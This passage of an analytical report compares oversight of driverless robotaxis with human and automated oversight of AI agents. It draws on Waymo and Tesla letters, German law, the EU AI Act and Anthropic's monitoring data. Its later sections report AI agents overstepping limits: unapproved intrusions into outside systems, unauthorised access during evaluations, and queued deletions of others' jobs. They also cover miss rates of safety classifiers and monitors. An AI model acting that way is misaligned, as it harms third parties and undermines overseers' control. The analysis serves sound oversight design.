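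Mahmood objected to relying on people in the Philippines during a local emergency. Jain replied that their location had made no difference, and the delays support his view. Waymo's overseas link adds about a tenth of a second each way, while cars stood for two minutes or more because nobody had answered.

Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said at the same hearing that the company had improved its staffing for major incidents, but he did not have a number when asked how many people it had added. Supervisor Myrna Melgar called the support system "adequate for the day-to-day" but inadequate for disasters. Neither she nor Waymo can prove their position without a figure for reserve staff.

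In May 2026, staff at the state regulator asked Waymo for more detail on how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, operational measures and messages to riders. San Diego's transit agency had already protested Waymo's expansion, arguing that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks as they had blocked streets in San Francisco. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, Huneycutt (2026) ruled that the protest raised policy questions outside the scope of staff's review and that the vehicles' safety on the road was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles. He approved the expansion on 14 August. His account of Waymo's disruption plans lists teams and procedures but no minimum number of people on duty.

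A different kind of surge had occurred six weeks earlier, when several Waymo cars ran out of battery while stuck in dense traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations and were removed by tow trucks, according to Tu.no's *«Selvkjørende» biler styres fra andre land* (2026). Remote assistants cannot recharge a car, so any shortage that night would have been of tow trucks and roadside crews, which none of the published ratios include.

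### Two readings of one number

The AV Market Strategist argues that if 70 people can cover 3,000 Waymo vehicles, the cars must handle the vast majority of situations alone and can no longer be called remote-controlled. The second claim holds up well. A remote driver can steer only one car at a time, so 70 people could drive at most 70 of the roughly 1,600 cars on the road.

Staffing ratios are weak evidence of how often cars need help. A company whose cars need help constantly can have the same ratio as one whose cars rarely need it, if its requests are short enough. Answering a yes-or-no question about a dark traffic signal takes far less time than drawing a path around a lorry. A ratio can also rise because a company lets its cars wait longer for an answer. When Waymo's ratio moves from 43 cars per remote assistant towards 50 or more, the cause could be better driving, quicker questions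 or longer queues, which would be worse for riders.

Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before an assistant answers. This suggests that the cars are more capable than a raw count of requests would imply. It also means that the staffing ratio is a poor measure of how often the cars request help, because a car that sends 20 requests and resolves 19 of them may add only one to the assistants' work. The cars in San Francisco were waiting for confirmation on requests they had not resolved themselves. A staffing ratio from a normal day measures the load after the cars have resolved the easy requests, so it does not show what the load would be on an evening when they cannot.

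The most useful figures Waymo could publish are the number of requests per 1,000 driverless miles that ended only because a person answered, and the average handling time. This count would exclude questions the cars resolved alone, which meets the company's objection to a raw count. The ceiling calculated above works out to about 350 such requests per 1,000 miles if each takes 30 seconds. A count of five would mean that the cars rarely depend on anyone, while 200 would mean that the high ratio comes mainly from quick answers.

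That number would still be an average, so it would not show whether Waymo has enough people when many cars stop at once. To judge that, a city preparing for the next blackout would need Waymo to report the share of help requests still unanswered after 120 seconds, the threshold California uses for stoppages, during the busiest hour of each month.

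## Who decides when the vehicle, the staff and the rider disagree

The ADS can reject a remote assistant's advice, and the rider may want something that neither has proposed. Who prevails depends on the decision. For example, whoever decides where a trip ends may not be the one who decides whether the vehicle may cross a solid line on the way.

### What a passenger can ask for

J3016 classes a robotaxi rider as a passenger, a person on board who has no role in driving. A passenger has no duty to watch the road or take over in an emergency, and no control over the steering or brakes.

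Robotaxi apps usually let riders ask for an early stop, call support or enter a new destination. Choosing a new destination is a strategic decision, but choosing where along the kerb to stop is a tactical one, so the ADS makes it. When a rider asks the car to pull over, it may therefore drive on for some distance before stopping.

Riders have reasons to use these controls, as some have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes, according to *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026). After a wrong turn, a rider may only want a correction, but someone frightened by the car's driving may want to get out at once.

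Who the rider reaches also matters. Steakley wrote that Tesla riders can request help from the remote staff directly and talk to them over two-way audio. Waymo has separate rider support, though its Event Response Team also deals with riders.

Motional's remote assistants have no access to cabin cameras, sensors or sound, Wempe wrote. This protects riders' privacy, but an assistant choosing a path around a blockage will not know that a passenger is ill unless a colleague tells them.

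### Nine decisions in three arrangements

The table compares Waymo's remote advice, Tesla's remote advice with remote driving as a last resort, and German technical supervision. The American entries are based mainly on the companies' letters to Senator Markey. The German entries are based on the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the Road Traffic Act as amended to November 2023, and on the supervisor rules in the 2022 ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr.

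"Not stated" means these texts do not settle the point. Markey asked about staff, not riders, so these gaps are not refusals to answer. A company's app or terms of service may fill some of them.

| Decision | Waymo | Tesla | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Rider, when booking; later changes not stated | Rider, when booking; staff can change it | Not stated |
| Changing the route or path | Staff suggest; vehicle decides | Staff can change it; vehicle's power to refuse not stated | Vehicle drives itself within its approved area; who sets the route not stated |
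| Stopping early | Vehicle; whether staff or rider can order a stop not stated | Rider can call staff; who can order a stop not stated | Vehicle, supervisor or any occupant |
| Releasing an unusual manoeuvre | Staff answer or suggest; vehicle decides | Staff, by changing the path, nudging the car or, as a last resort, driving it | Supervisor |
| Refusing it | Vehicle | Vehicle can deny staff direct control; otherwise not stated | Supervisor; also the vehicle, if people would be in danger |
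| Moving after a crash | Vehicle pulls over; crash team can nudge a stopped car off a fast road | Not stated for crashes; staff can nudge or drive a stuck car | Supervisor, after investigating; vehicle must leave the road at once if it endangers traffic |
| Ending service | Company; which staff not stated | Not stated | Supervisor can deactivate a vehicle; authorities can revoke permits |
| Unlocking doors | Not stated | Staff; rider's control not stated | Not stated |
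| Speaking to police | Event Response Team | Not stated | Not stated |

The most important safety gap is in Tesla's entry on refusing a manoeuvre. Besides the speed cap and the connection check, Steakley mentioned a limit on acceleration and wrote that Tesla may restrict some functions depending on the vehicle's situation. Unlike McNamara, writing about Waymo, she did not write that the ADS rejects an unsafe path. Tesla's ADS may do so, since it normally goes on driving, but her letter does not establish which one the vehicle follows when a staff member's path conflicts with the ADS's plan.

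German law also limits the supervisor's discretion. The supervisor must release a manoeuvre once the data are good enough and traffic would not be in danger. The federal government had proposed this duty without the condition about traffic. Parliament's transport committee added it, along with an explicit duty to assess the manoeuvre, so the supervisor now has a clear legal reason to refuse.

If German authorities revoke a vehicle permit or the approval of an operating area, an objection or lawsuit does not suspend the decision.

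### The German emergency stop

Section 1e(2) of the enacted German law, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's text, gives occupants the same power as the supervisor to deactivate the vehicle at any time. The American letters leave open whether occupants have that power.

The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021) traces the idea of letting passengers stop the vehicle to discussions with consumer advocates. The committee expected this to make passengers feel safer. It called the control an emergency stop, although the vehicle still determines where it halts.

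Pressing the stop also means the supervisor must contact the occupants without delay, which section 1f(2) requires whoever caused the stop. The Act sets no limit in seconds and does not cover what the supervisor must do if nobody answers.

Any occupant can stop a shared shuttle by pressing the button, and the Act gives the others no way to overrule them. The occupants cannot restart the trip, because the supervisor must investigate the stop first. If one passenger presses the button by mistake, the others have to wait for the investigation or get out. A prankster could use the button to keep a supervisor busy, although the keeper must record when the autonomous function was switched off.

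If a disagreement ends in a crash, the people involved can require the keeper to give them the stored data they need for their claims. The committee wanted them to be able to find out, for example, whether the supervisor had released a manoeuvre. It expected many keepers to hire a service company with several employees. A victim would then find it hard to learn how the supervisor on duty had reacted, while the keeper is easier to identify.

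### Getting out where the car will not stop

Suppose a rider feels sick on a busy road. There is a parking bay 500 metres ahead, but the rider wants to get out now. The ADS will not stop in the traffic lane.

In a Waymo car, the rider can ask for a stop and speak to support. If the car sends a help request, a remote assistant can suggest a path to the kerb, but the ADS still decides whether to take it. The car may therefore drive past a place that the rider and the assistant have agreed on. McNamara's letter does not establish whether support staff can require the car to stop, or whether the rider can open a door while the car is stopped in a queue.

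Tesla's staff have more ways to help. They can talk to the rider, set the parking bay as the new destination and unlock the doors after the car arrives. They cannot drive the car remotely while it is moving at normal speed. But if the car stops in a traffic jam, staff may be able to let the rider out into a live lane. Unlocking the doors is therefore a safety decision, even though J3016 does not count it as driving. The letter does not cover when staff may unlock the doors, or whether the rider can open a locked door without them.

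In Germany, the rider can use the emergency stop, and the vehicle must then choose the safest place to stop, which may well be the same parking bay. At 50 km/h, the shuttle would reach it in about 36 seconds, not counting braking time. The result could be almost the same as in Tesla's case, but the German rider does not need anyone's consent to end the trip. The supervisor must then contact the rider, which helps if the rider is too ill to continue.

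A binding stop matters most when support staff are busy or disagree with the rider. In an ordinary taxi, a passenger can argue with the driver, who can see that they are unwell. A driverless fleet has to replace that with a control that works even if nobody answers. The German approach provides one but lets the ADS avoid the worst places to stop, which seems better than letting either side decide everything.

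The car should also tell the rider what it is doing. A rider who presses a stop button and feels the car continue may think the button has failed and try to open the door. A message such as "stopping in 30 seconds" would be a simple way to reduce that risk.

### A rider whom staff cannot wake

The opposite problem arises when a rider expresses no wish. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Ditto Kasendar's late-night robotaxi ride home from a friend's birthday party the previous year. He remembered soft music, then Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking whether he was OK.

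A taxi driver would turn round and wake an unresponsive passenger. Remote staff can speak through the car if the company gives them audio, but they cannot touch the passenger. The passenger may be asleep, drunk or seriously ill, and a camera image may not show which.

The decisions in the table apply to this case in an awkward order. The car has reached the rider's chosen destination, so the trip appears to be over, but somebody must still decide whether to leave the doors locked, open them, move the car or call for help.

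Tesla's staff can unlock the doors, which could save firefighters from breaking a window. Unlocking them before help arrives could expose a sleeping rider to theft or assault. But staff connect to a car only after a request, and a sleeping rider cannot make one, so the ADS would have to detect the problem and send the request.

Waymo's McNamara did not describe what the Event Response Team does if a rider fails to wake. It is also unclear whether the team could send the car to a depot, where an employee could check on the rider in person. If the rider is asleep, that might be better than leaving the car at the kerb, but it would take the rider somewhere they did not choose. If the rider is ill, the drive could delay help.

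German law does not fully settle the matter either. The supervisor must contact the occupants once the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, and an ordinary arrival is not one. The duty would apply if the supervisor deactivated the vehicle at the kerb. A sensible operator would contact a sleeping rider anyway, but the rule covers passengers better when their journey stops unexpectedly than when they sleep through a normal arrival.

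Calling an ambulance every time a rider does not respond would be cautious but expensive. Suppose one in 10,000 of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides ended with an unresponsive rider, and one in 50 of those riders were ill. Waymo would make 40 calls a week, and fewer than one a week would reach someone who needed treatment. These invented rates show why a company needs a step between speaking through the car and calling 911, though real rates could justify a different answer.

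Before calling 911 about a rider who does not respond, staff could sound a louder alarm, phone the rider, and then send a roadside worker if one is close. These checks should have a short time limit, and staff should skip them and call 911 at once if they can see signs of injury or breathing trouble. Staff should have instructions for this decision, because without them whoever answers first could send firefighters to a healthy sleeper or leave a dying person alone.

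### Refusing, releasing and stopping

These conflicts involve three separate powers, and someone can have one without the others. Releasing a manoeuvre lets the vehicle do something it would otherwise avoid. Refusing a manoeuvre blocks it, which may leave the vehicle waiting. Stopping ends the trip or interrupts a vehicle that is already moving.

Germany separates the roles of vehicle, staff and rider most clearly. The supervisor can refuse to approve an unusual manoeuvre, and the vehicle must not carry out one that endangers people, so neither can complete such a manoeuvre alone. The vehicle can stop itself, and the supervisor or an occupant can also stop it without anyone else's agreement.

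At Waymo, the automated driving system (ADS) decides whether to proceed, though wrong information from staff can lead it to proceed when it shouldn't, as happened beside the school bus in Austin. At Tesla, by contrast, staff can sometimes drive the vehicle themselves once the ADS grants them access.

The power to stop the vehicle is the most widely shared one in Germany, and probably in the American services too, if a rider's request in the app counts. This makes sense because a mistaken stop usually wastes time, while wrongly letting the vehicle move can send it into someone's path. A designer who doubts the ADS's judgement can therefore let many people stop the vehicle but very few set it moving.

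The power to start again is narrower, which can leave a rider stuck. Suppose strangers surround a taxi and bang on its windows. The rider wants to leave, but the ADS detects people in front of the taxi and waits. An emergency stop does not help, because the rider is in danger while the taxi stands still. A human driver might edge forward, but a German supervisor cannot make the vehicle do so if that would endanger the people outside, even if those people are the threat. Staff can call the police and talk to the rider, and they should keep the doors locked if they can.

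### When stopping does harm

Stopping is also dangerous on a fast road, in a tunnel or on a railway crossing. A vehicle that stops in a junction may block an ambulance, affecting a patient who has no say in the decision. During the San Francisco blackout, stopped Waymo cars held up fire trucks and buses. Waymo's 2 mph tool is a response to the same problem on fast roads. But after a collision, moving can be worse than blocking the road, as happened in Cruise's crash.

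German law requires a dangerously stopped vehicle to be removed before the supervisor investigates, so the investigation does not prolong the obstruction. The company still needs enough field staff to move the vehicle.

The riders' stop button needs a similar exception for urgent danger. If smoke fills the cabin, a rider may need to get out immediately, even beside moving traffic, but a rider who has changed their mind about the trip can wait for the next parking bay. The button sends the same signal in both cases, so the vehicle needs other information to tell them apart. It could detect smoke, or the rider could select "medical emergency" or "fire" on the screen, but a frightened rider may press the wrong option.

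A person could resolve that ambiguity by asking the rider what is wrong while the vehicle is still looking for a place to stop. The supervisor's duty under the Act depends on the vehicle entering a minimal risk condition, so a company could treat the duty as starting only once the vehicle has stopped. Opening the audio link as soon as the rider presses the button would be safer. For this to work, someone must be free to answer and have the power to change where the vehicle stops.

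## What the fleet roles imply for the staff who oversee AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps using software tools, such as a web browser or command line. An agent operator is a company that deploys agents for its own work or for customers. Like the operator of a driverless fleet, it must decide which actions the agents may take alone, who answers their requests for help, and who can stop them. Its oversight staff are the employees who watch the agents, approve or correct their actions, or stop them.

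Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, which sells agents and runs thousands of them itself. It has a commercial interest in showing that agents need little supervision, so its figures warrant the same caution as Waymo's. They are still far more detailed than anything the fleet operators told Senator Markey about help requests.

### Prompts, monitors and pauses

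Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs code on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent originally asked for the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. These requests resemble a vehicle's request for help, but the agent sends one before almost every step that changes something, and the person who answers is usually the user who set the task.

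Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscriptions since 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A classifier, a separate automated check, reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to requesting approval for each action. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

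Anthropic uses more layers of checks for its own agents. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and a second system analyses the agents' activity afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the monitoring should also catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. Each week the second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to a person.

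An agent operator can also halt a whole category of work. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic cut back its AI testing after its models had hacked outside organisations, and quoted the company's admission that its use of agents had outgrown its traditional monitoring. Waymo similarly suspended rides during the San Francisco blackout. In both cases, managers reduced or stopped work because better answers to individual requests would not have been enough.

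### How often people approve without checking

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably routine, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which they can judge against their own aims. That is 13 times the rejection rate for single commands.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

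The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only six that the classifier had allowed. Using both checks on every command would therefore have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so a second check adds little when the person doing it is no longer paying attention.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a programmer protecting a company's database would probably do better. Data from real sessions is consistent with the test results, though. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, an AI model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose the mode, so part of the difference may come from who chose which mode and for what work.

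The programmer Simon Willison agreed that constant confirmation does not make behaviour safe, but pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Attackers can also look for whatever a check misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic says that strengthening it in response cut the share it missed from 12% to 7%.

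Many users had stopped approving individual actions before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, though its data do not show how closely they watch.

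### How often agents stop to ask

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests the agent has some ability to recognise its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns to find out why Claude stopped. Claude stopped to present a choice between approaches in 35% of them, to collect test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, and to clarify an incomplete request in 13%. It stopped to get approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. Most of Claude's questions therefore concern what the user wants or knows, whereas the vehicle in AVSC's roadworks example needs permission to use the hard shoulder.

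People also step in less often than they used to. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 3.3 times per Claude Code session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. As with Waymo's staffing ratio, these changes may reflect better work or only a higher threshold for involving a person.

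### Matching the roles

Each fleet role has a rough counterpart among the people who oversee agents, although one person may hold several of these roles.

| Fleet role | Closest counterpart | What the person can do | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | The person who answers an agent's question or approves an action | Give information or permission, while the agent does the work | Often the user, who may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day |
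| Remote driver | The person who takes over the session | Type the commands, edit the files or finish the task | The work can usually wait while the person reads |
| Technical supervisor | A named employee with the power to stop agents | Release unusual actions, stop an agent and investigate | EU law will require something similar only for high-risk uses |

Under J3016, a person's role depends on what they are doing at a given moment, and this approach also works well for people overseeing AI agents. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 user interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, which is close to remote assistance. In another 7%, they wanted to take the next step themselves, which is a takeover.

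An experienced user who lets an agent run and watches it, ready to interrupt, is harder to match to a fleet role. Under the British definition, someone who monitors a vehicle so they can make an immediate safety-critical intervention is a remote driver, even if they never touch the controls. By that standard, a user who turns on auto-approval has more responsibility than one who answers prompts, because they have to notice the agent's mistakes themselves.

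### Scales of agent autonomy

Several researchers have tried to define levels for AI agents, as J3016 did for vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role of the user, who can be a person or another AI agent.

| Level | The user's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Directs the work; the agent helps on request |
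| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences; may have no means of taking over |
| L4 | Approver | Resolves blockers, supplies credentials and signs off consequential actions |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and has only an emergency off-switch |

An "operator" on this scale is a user who directs the work, not the company that deploys the agent.

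The line between advising and taking over falls between L2 and L3. A remote driver is like the L2 collaborator, who can take over the agent's work. A remote assistant who suggests a path is like the L3 consultant, who can only pause the agent, send messages or request changes. Germany's technical supervisor can approve actions like the L4 approver and switch the system off like the L5 observer, but also has a duty to investigate, which the scale doesn't include.

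In Feng's scale, as in J3016, the level is a design choice, so a very capable agent can still be L1 if its developer leaves every important decision to the user. An SAE Level 4 vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help, but an L4 agent turns to its user when it cannot continue. The L4 definition does not require the agent to leave its work in a safe state if nobody answers.

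Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates". A third party, such as a government agency, would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with a particular set of tools in a particular environment. The certificate would have to be renewed if the tools or the environment changed. This is closer to Germany's permits for vehicles and operating areas than to J3016, whose levels the manufacturer assigns. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it with no user involvement, then increase the involvement until the agent reached a set success rate. This measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, not whether it requests help before doing something harmful.

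Labels can mislead because their meanings vary between scales. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng's levels and traces the idea back through J3016 to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which a "consultant" is an AI that advises a person, whereas in Feng's scale the consultant is a person who advises the AI. Anthropic rates its own research and development on a third scale, from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose second-highest level covers work that the AI mostly completes from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports that 26% of the company's research and development work had reached that level by August.

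A single autonomy level may not be enough to describe a system. In Germany, a robotaxi's rider is close to an L5 observer with an off-switch, while its supervisor is an L4 approver. An agent that serves a company's customers could likewise have one level for the customer and another for the oversight staff.

### The EU AI Act's version of a supervisor

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contain the closest legal counterpart to Germany's technical supervisor. They apply to high-risk systems, which include many used for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that writes ordinary software would not. Road vehicles remain mostly under separate type-approval law.

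Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able, as far as is appropriate, to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

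Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For an agent, this is normally the agent operator. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

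Under both the AI Act and the German traffic rules, a person must be able to stop the machine. The German rules are much more specific about that person. They prescribe an engineering or technician's qualification, require the vehicle's keeper to send proof of it to an authority, and make the supervisor investigate each stop. The AI Act leaves the qualifications to the deployer and does not generally require a person to approve each unusual action. One exception is remote identification of people from biometric data, such as their faces, where two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A similar second opinion might have caught the wrong answer at the Austin school bus.

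Neither article applies yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

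### How many people 30,000 agents need

In February 2026, Waymo had one remote assistant on duty for about every 43 vehicles. At that ratio, Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents would need about 700 people on duty at a time, or about 2,900 employees working 40-hour weeks to provide cover around the clock. Waymo's ratio for moving cars, estimated at one assistant for every 23, is a fairer comparison because all 30,000 agents are at work. It would put about 1,300 people on duty at a time.

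Neither figure is very useful for planning because, as with cars, the workload depends on how often each agent needs a person and how long an answer takes. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or roughly 45 per agent per hour. The online monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or some 21,000 in the month. The table uses invented handling times to estimate how many people Anthropic would need at every hour of the week if staff handled different parts of this work.

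| What people would review | Volume | Assumed time each | People on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1 billion a month | 10 seconds | About 3,700 |
| Every flagged transcript | 100,000 a week | 5 minutes | About 50 |
| Every blocked action | 21,000 a month | 2 minutes | About 1 |
| Only the most serious cases | 50 a week | 1 hour | Fewer than 1 |

Overseeing the same 30,000 agents could therefore take thousands of people or hardly any. Anthropic's description is closest to the last row, since automated systems handle the rest. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the offline system flags one to two transcripts per 1,000. If so, the system covers 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people look at about one in a million at most.

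This puts most of the burden on the monitors. If every block was justified and the online monitor caught 89% of the actions it should block, as the Claude Code classifier did in the tester study, it would have missed about 2,600 harmful actions in August. The real number could be far lower, since many blocked actions may have been harmless and the internal monitor may be better. A count of blocked actions is of little use without an estimate of how many harmful actions the monitor misses.

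### What agent operators could copy

Agent operators could adopt several fleet practices with little change, starting with separating advice from takeover. Waymo's assistants can open only the tools they are certified to use. Similarly, someone who approves database changes does not need permission to make them. Without that permission, someone who steals the approver's account can give false approvals but cannot change the data directly. Taking over requires broader access and a different skill because the person inherits half-finished work. Tesla's remote drivers hit a fence and a barricade after taking control of cars that had stopped in awkward places. The record should also show which steps the agent took and which the person took, or nobody will be able to trace an error.

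Agent operators could also certify staff by task, as Waymo does for each type of request. Someone who can judge a customer's refund may be unable to judge a command that deletes files. To test approvers, a company could repeat Anthropic's experiment by slipping a fake dangerous command into the ordinary prompts and recording whether the approver refuses it. Testing late in a shift matters as much as testing at the start. At one prompt every 90 seconds, an approver would handle 50 prompts in 75 minutes, which is how long May Mobility's staff work before a compulsory break. The experiment did not test whether a break restores attention, but a company could use the same method to find out.

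Surges in requests for help may be worse with agents than with cars. Thousands of agents can run on the same model and depend on the same services, so one failed login server could make all of them send the same question. If each of 30,000 agents sent one two-minute question, 700 people would need nearly an hour and a half to clear the queue. Waymo's fix for dark traffic signals suggests having one person answer for a whole group of agents instead. Staff would first have to check that the cases are alike, because a wrong answer would affect every agent in the group.

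German keepers must record each manoeuvre that a supervisor releases. A useful log for AI agents would include what the approver saw, what they answered, how long they took, and what the agent did next. An approval given within half a second is good evidence that the approver did not read the prompt. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes a service that Anthropic opened to eligible business customers on 23 November. The customer's security team reviews transcripts that Anthropic's system has flagged for possible misuse, while Anthropic receives only monitoring data about them. The service is meant to catch attackers, but a similar arrangement could let an agent operator examine its agents' mistakes without showing private records to the model's developer.

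The German rules are also a reason to give one person on each shift the duty to stop agents. That person would need the authority to act without persuading the team whose deadline depends on the work. Nobody can follow 30,000 agents individually, so in practice the person would stop groups, such as every agent with access to a particular system. A company's administrators can already turn off Claude Code's auto mode for the whole organisation, but the German rule goes further by making someone responsible for stopping the vehicles.

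### Where the comparison breaks down

Remote assistance depends on the vehicle recognising that it needs help. Staff who only answer an AI agent's questions depend on the agent in the same way, and they would have seen none of the following cases in time. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack no one had approved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes smaller cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the report's cases involved American government websites, though Anthropic said they had minimal real-world impact. In another case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked the attempt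 and asked the user what to do. An independent monitor partly solves this problem because it does not rely on the agent to recognise its own mistakes.

A fleet also relies on its vehicles having a safe stopped state. Agents are easier to stop safely in one respect, because a paused agent blocks no junction and can usually wait overnight for an answer. But the pause is safe only if nothing the agent has started continues without it. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across some 2,000 groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed other people's training jobs. A classifier blocked the commands before they ran. Had it missed them, stopping the agent a minute later might not have cancelled the queue. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible, or about 8,000 actions.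 A stop procedure for agents therefore has to cancel or undo pending work as well as halt the agent.

An AI agent's operating area is harder to mark out than a vehicle's, because an agent can reach whatever its accounts, tools and network connection allow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security evaluations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A German shuttle must stop by itself at the edge of its approved area, whereas the boundary in these evaluations existed only in Claude's instructions. Restricting an agent's tools and network access gives it something closer to a real operating area, provided that someone other than the agent tests the restrictions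 before work begins and after every change.

Waymo's assistants can often answer within seconds because the question concerns a street they can see. An agent's next command may depend on hours of earlier work, and a programmer may need to read several files to judge it. The Decoder reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If each of 30,000 agents needed one decision a day, two-minute reviews would occupy about 42 people around the clock, and 15-minute reviews about 310. A company under pressure to keep its agents busy may shorten the reviews, which would make them less useful. Staff would use their time better by approving plans and consequential actions and leaving routine commands to an automated check. Users' much higher rejection rate for plans supports this.

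Harm from an agent can also stay hidden for months. A collision usually triggers a vehicle's sensors, although the Austin school bus violations came to light mainly because the buses had cameras. Anthropic found three of its four security incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no other cases as severe. If the company had deleted its logs after six months, the minimum in the EU AI Act, the evidence of the January incident could have been gone. Agent operators need to keep records for longer than a fleet does for a traffic violation, and they need staff who search old records for unreported harm.

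### A user has more power than a rider

Unlike a robotaxi rider, who chooses a destination and takes no part in the driving, an agent's user writes the task, supplies passwords, corrects mistakes and may change the requirements halfway through. Such changes were the reason for 5% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample. The user can therefore answer many questions better than a staff member who doesn't know them. Only the user knows, for example, which of two report formats they prefer or whether an old file still matters.

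The user can also cause the danger. Someone in a hurry may tell an agent to skip a test or send confidential files to a personal account. The user benefits if the agent finishes the task, but the harm may fall on a colleague, a customer or the owner of a website that the agent visits. Oversight staff have to protect these people, much as a technical supervisor in Germany must refuse a manoeuvre that endangers other road users, even if the passenger wants it.

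The powers to stop, refuse and release in driverless fleets suggest a way to divide decisions about AI agents. Users and oversight staff should both be able to stop an agent, just as occupants and technical supervisors in Germany can both stop a driverless vehicle. Who can release a risky action could depend on who would bear the harm. For example, a user could approve deleting their own draft, but the company would decide whether its source code may leave the company.

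Anthropic already applies part of this rule. Claude Code's classifier should never approve sending code or secrets outside the user's environment, and organisations can add other prohibitions. A user who wants to take a prohibited action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. That user is then acting like a remote driver rather than an adviser, and should be responsible for the result.

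Users can send an AI agent new instructions throughout a task, so an earlier approval may no longer fit the work. For example, if a user approves a plan to clean up a customer database and later adds a second database, the agent may treat the approval as covering both. In Germany, the technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle approves one manoeuvre at a time. Agent operators could similarly tie each approval of a consequential action to named files, systems or amounts of money.

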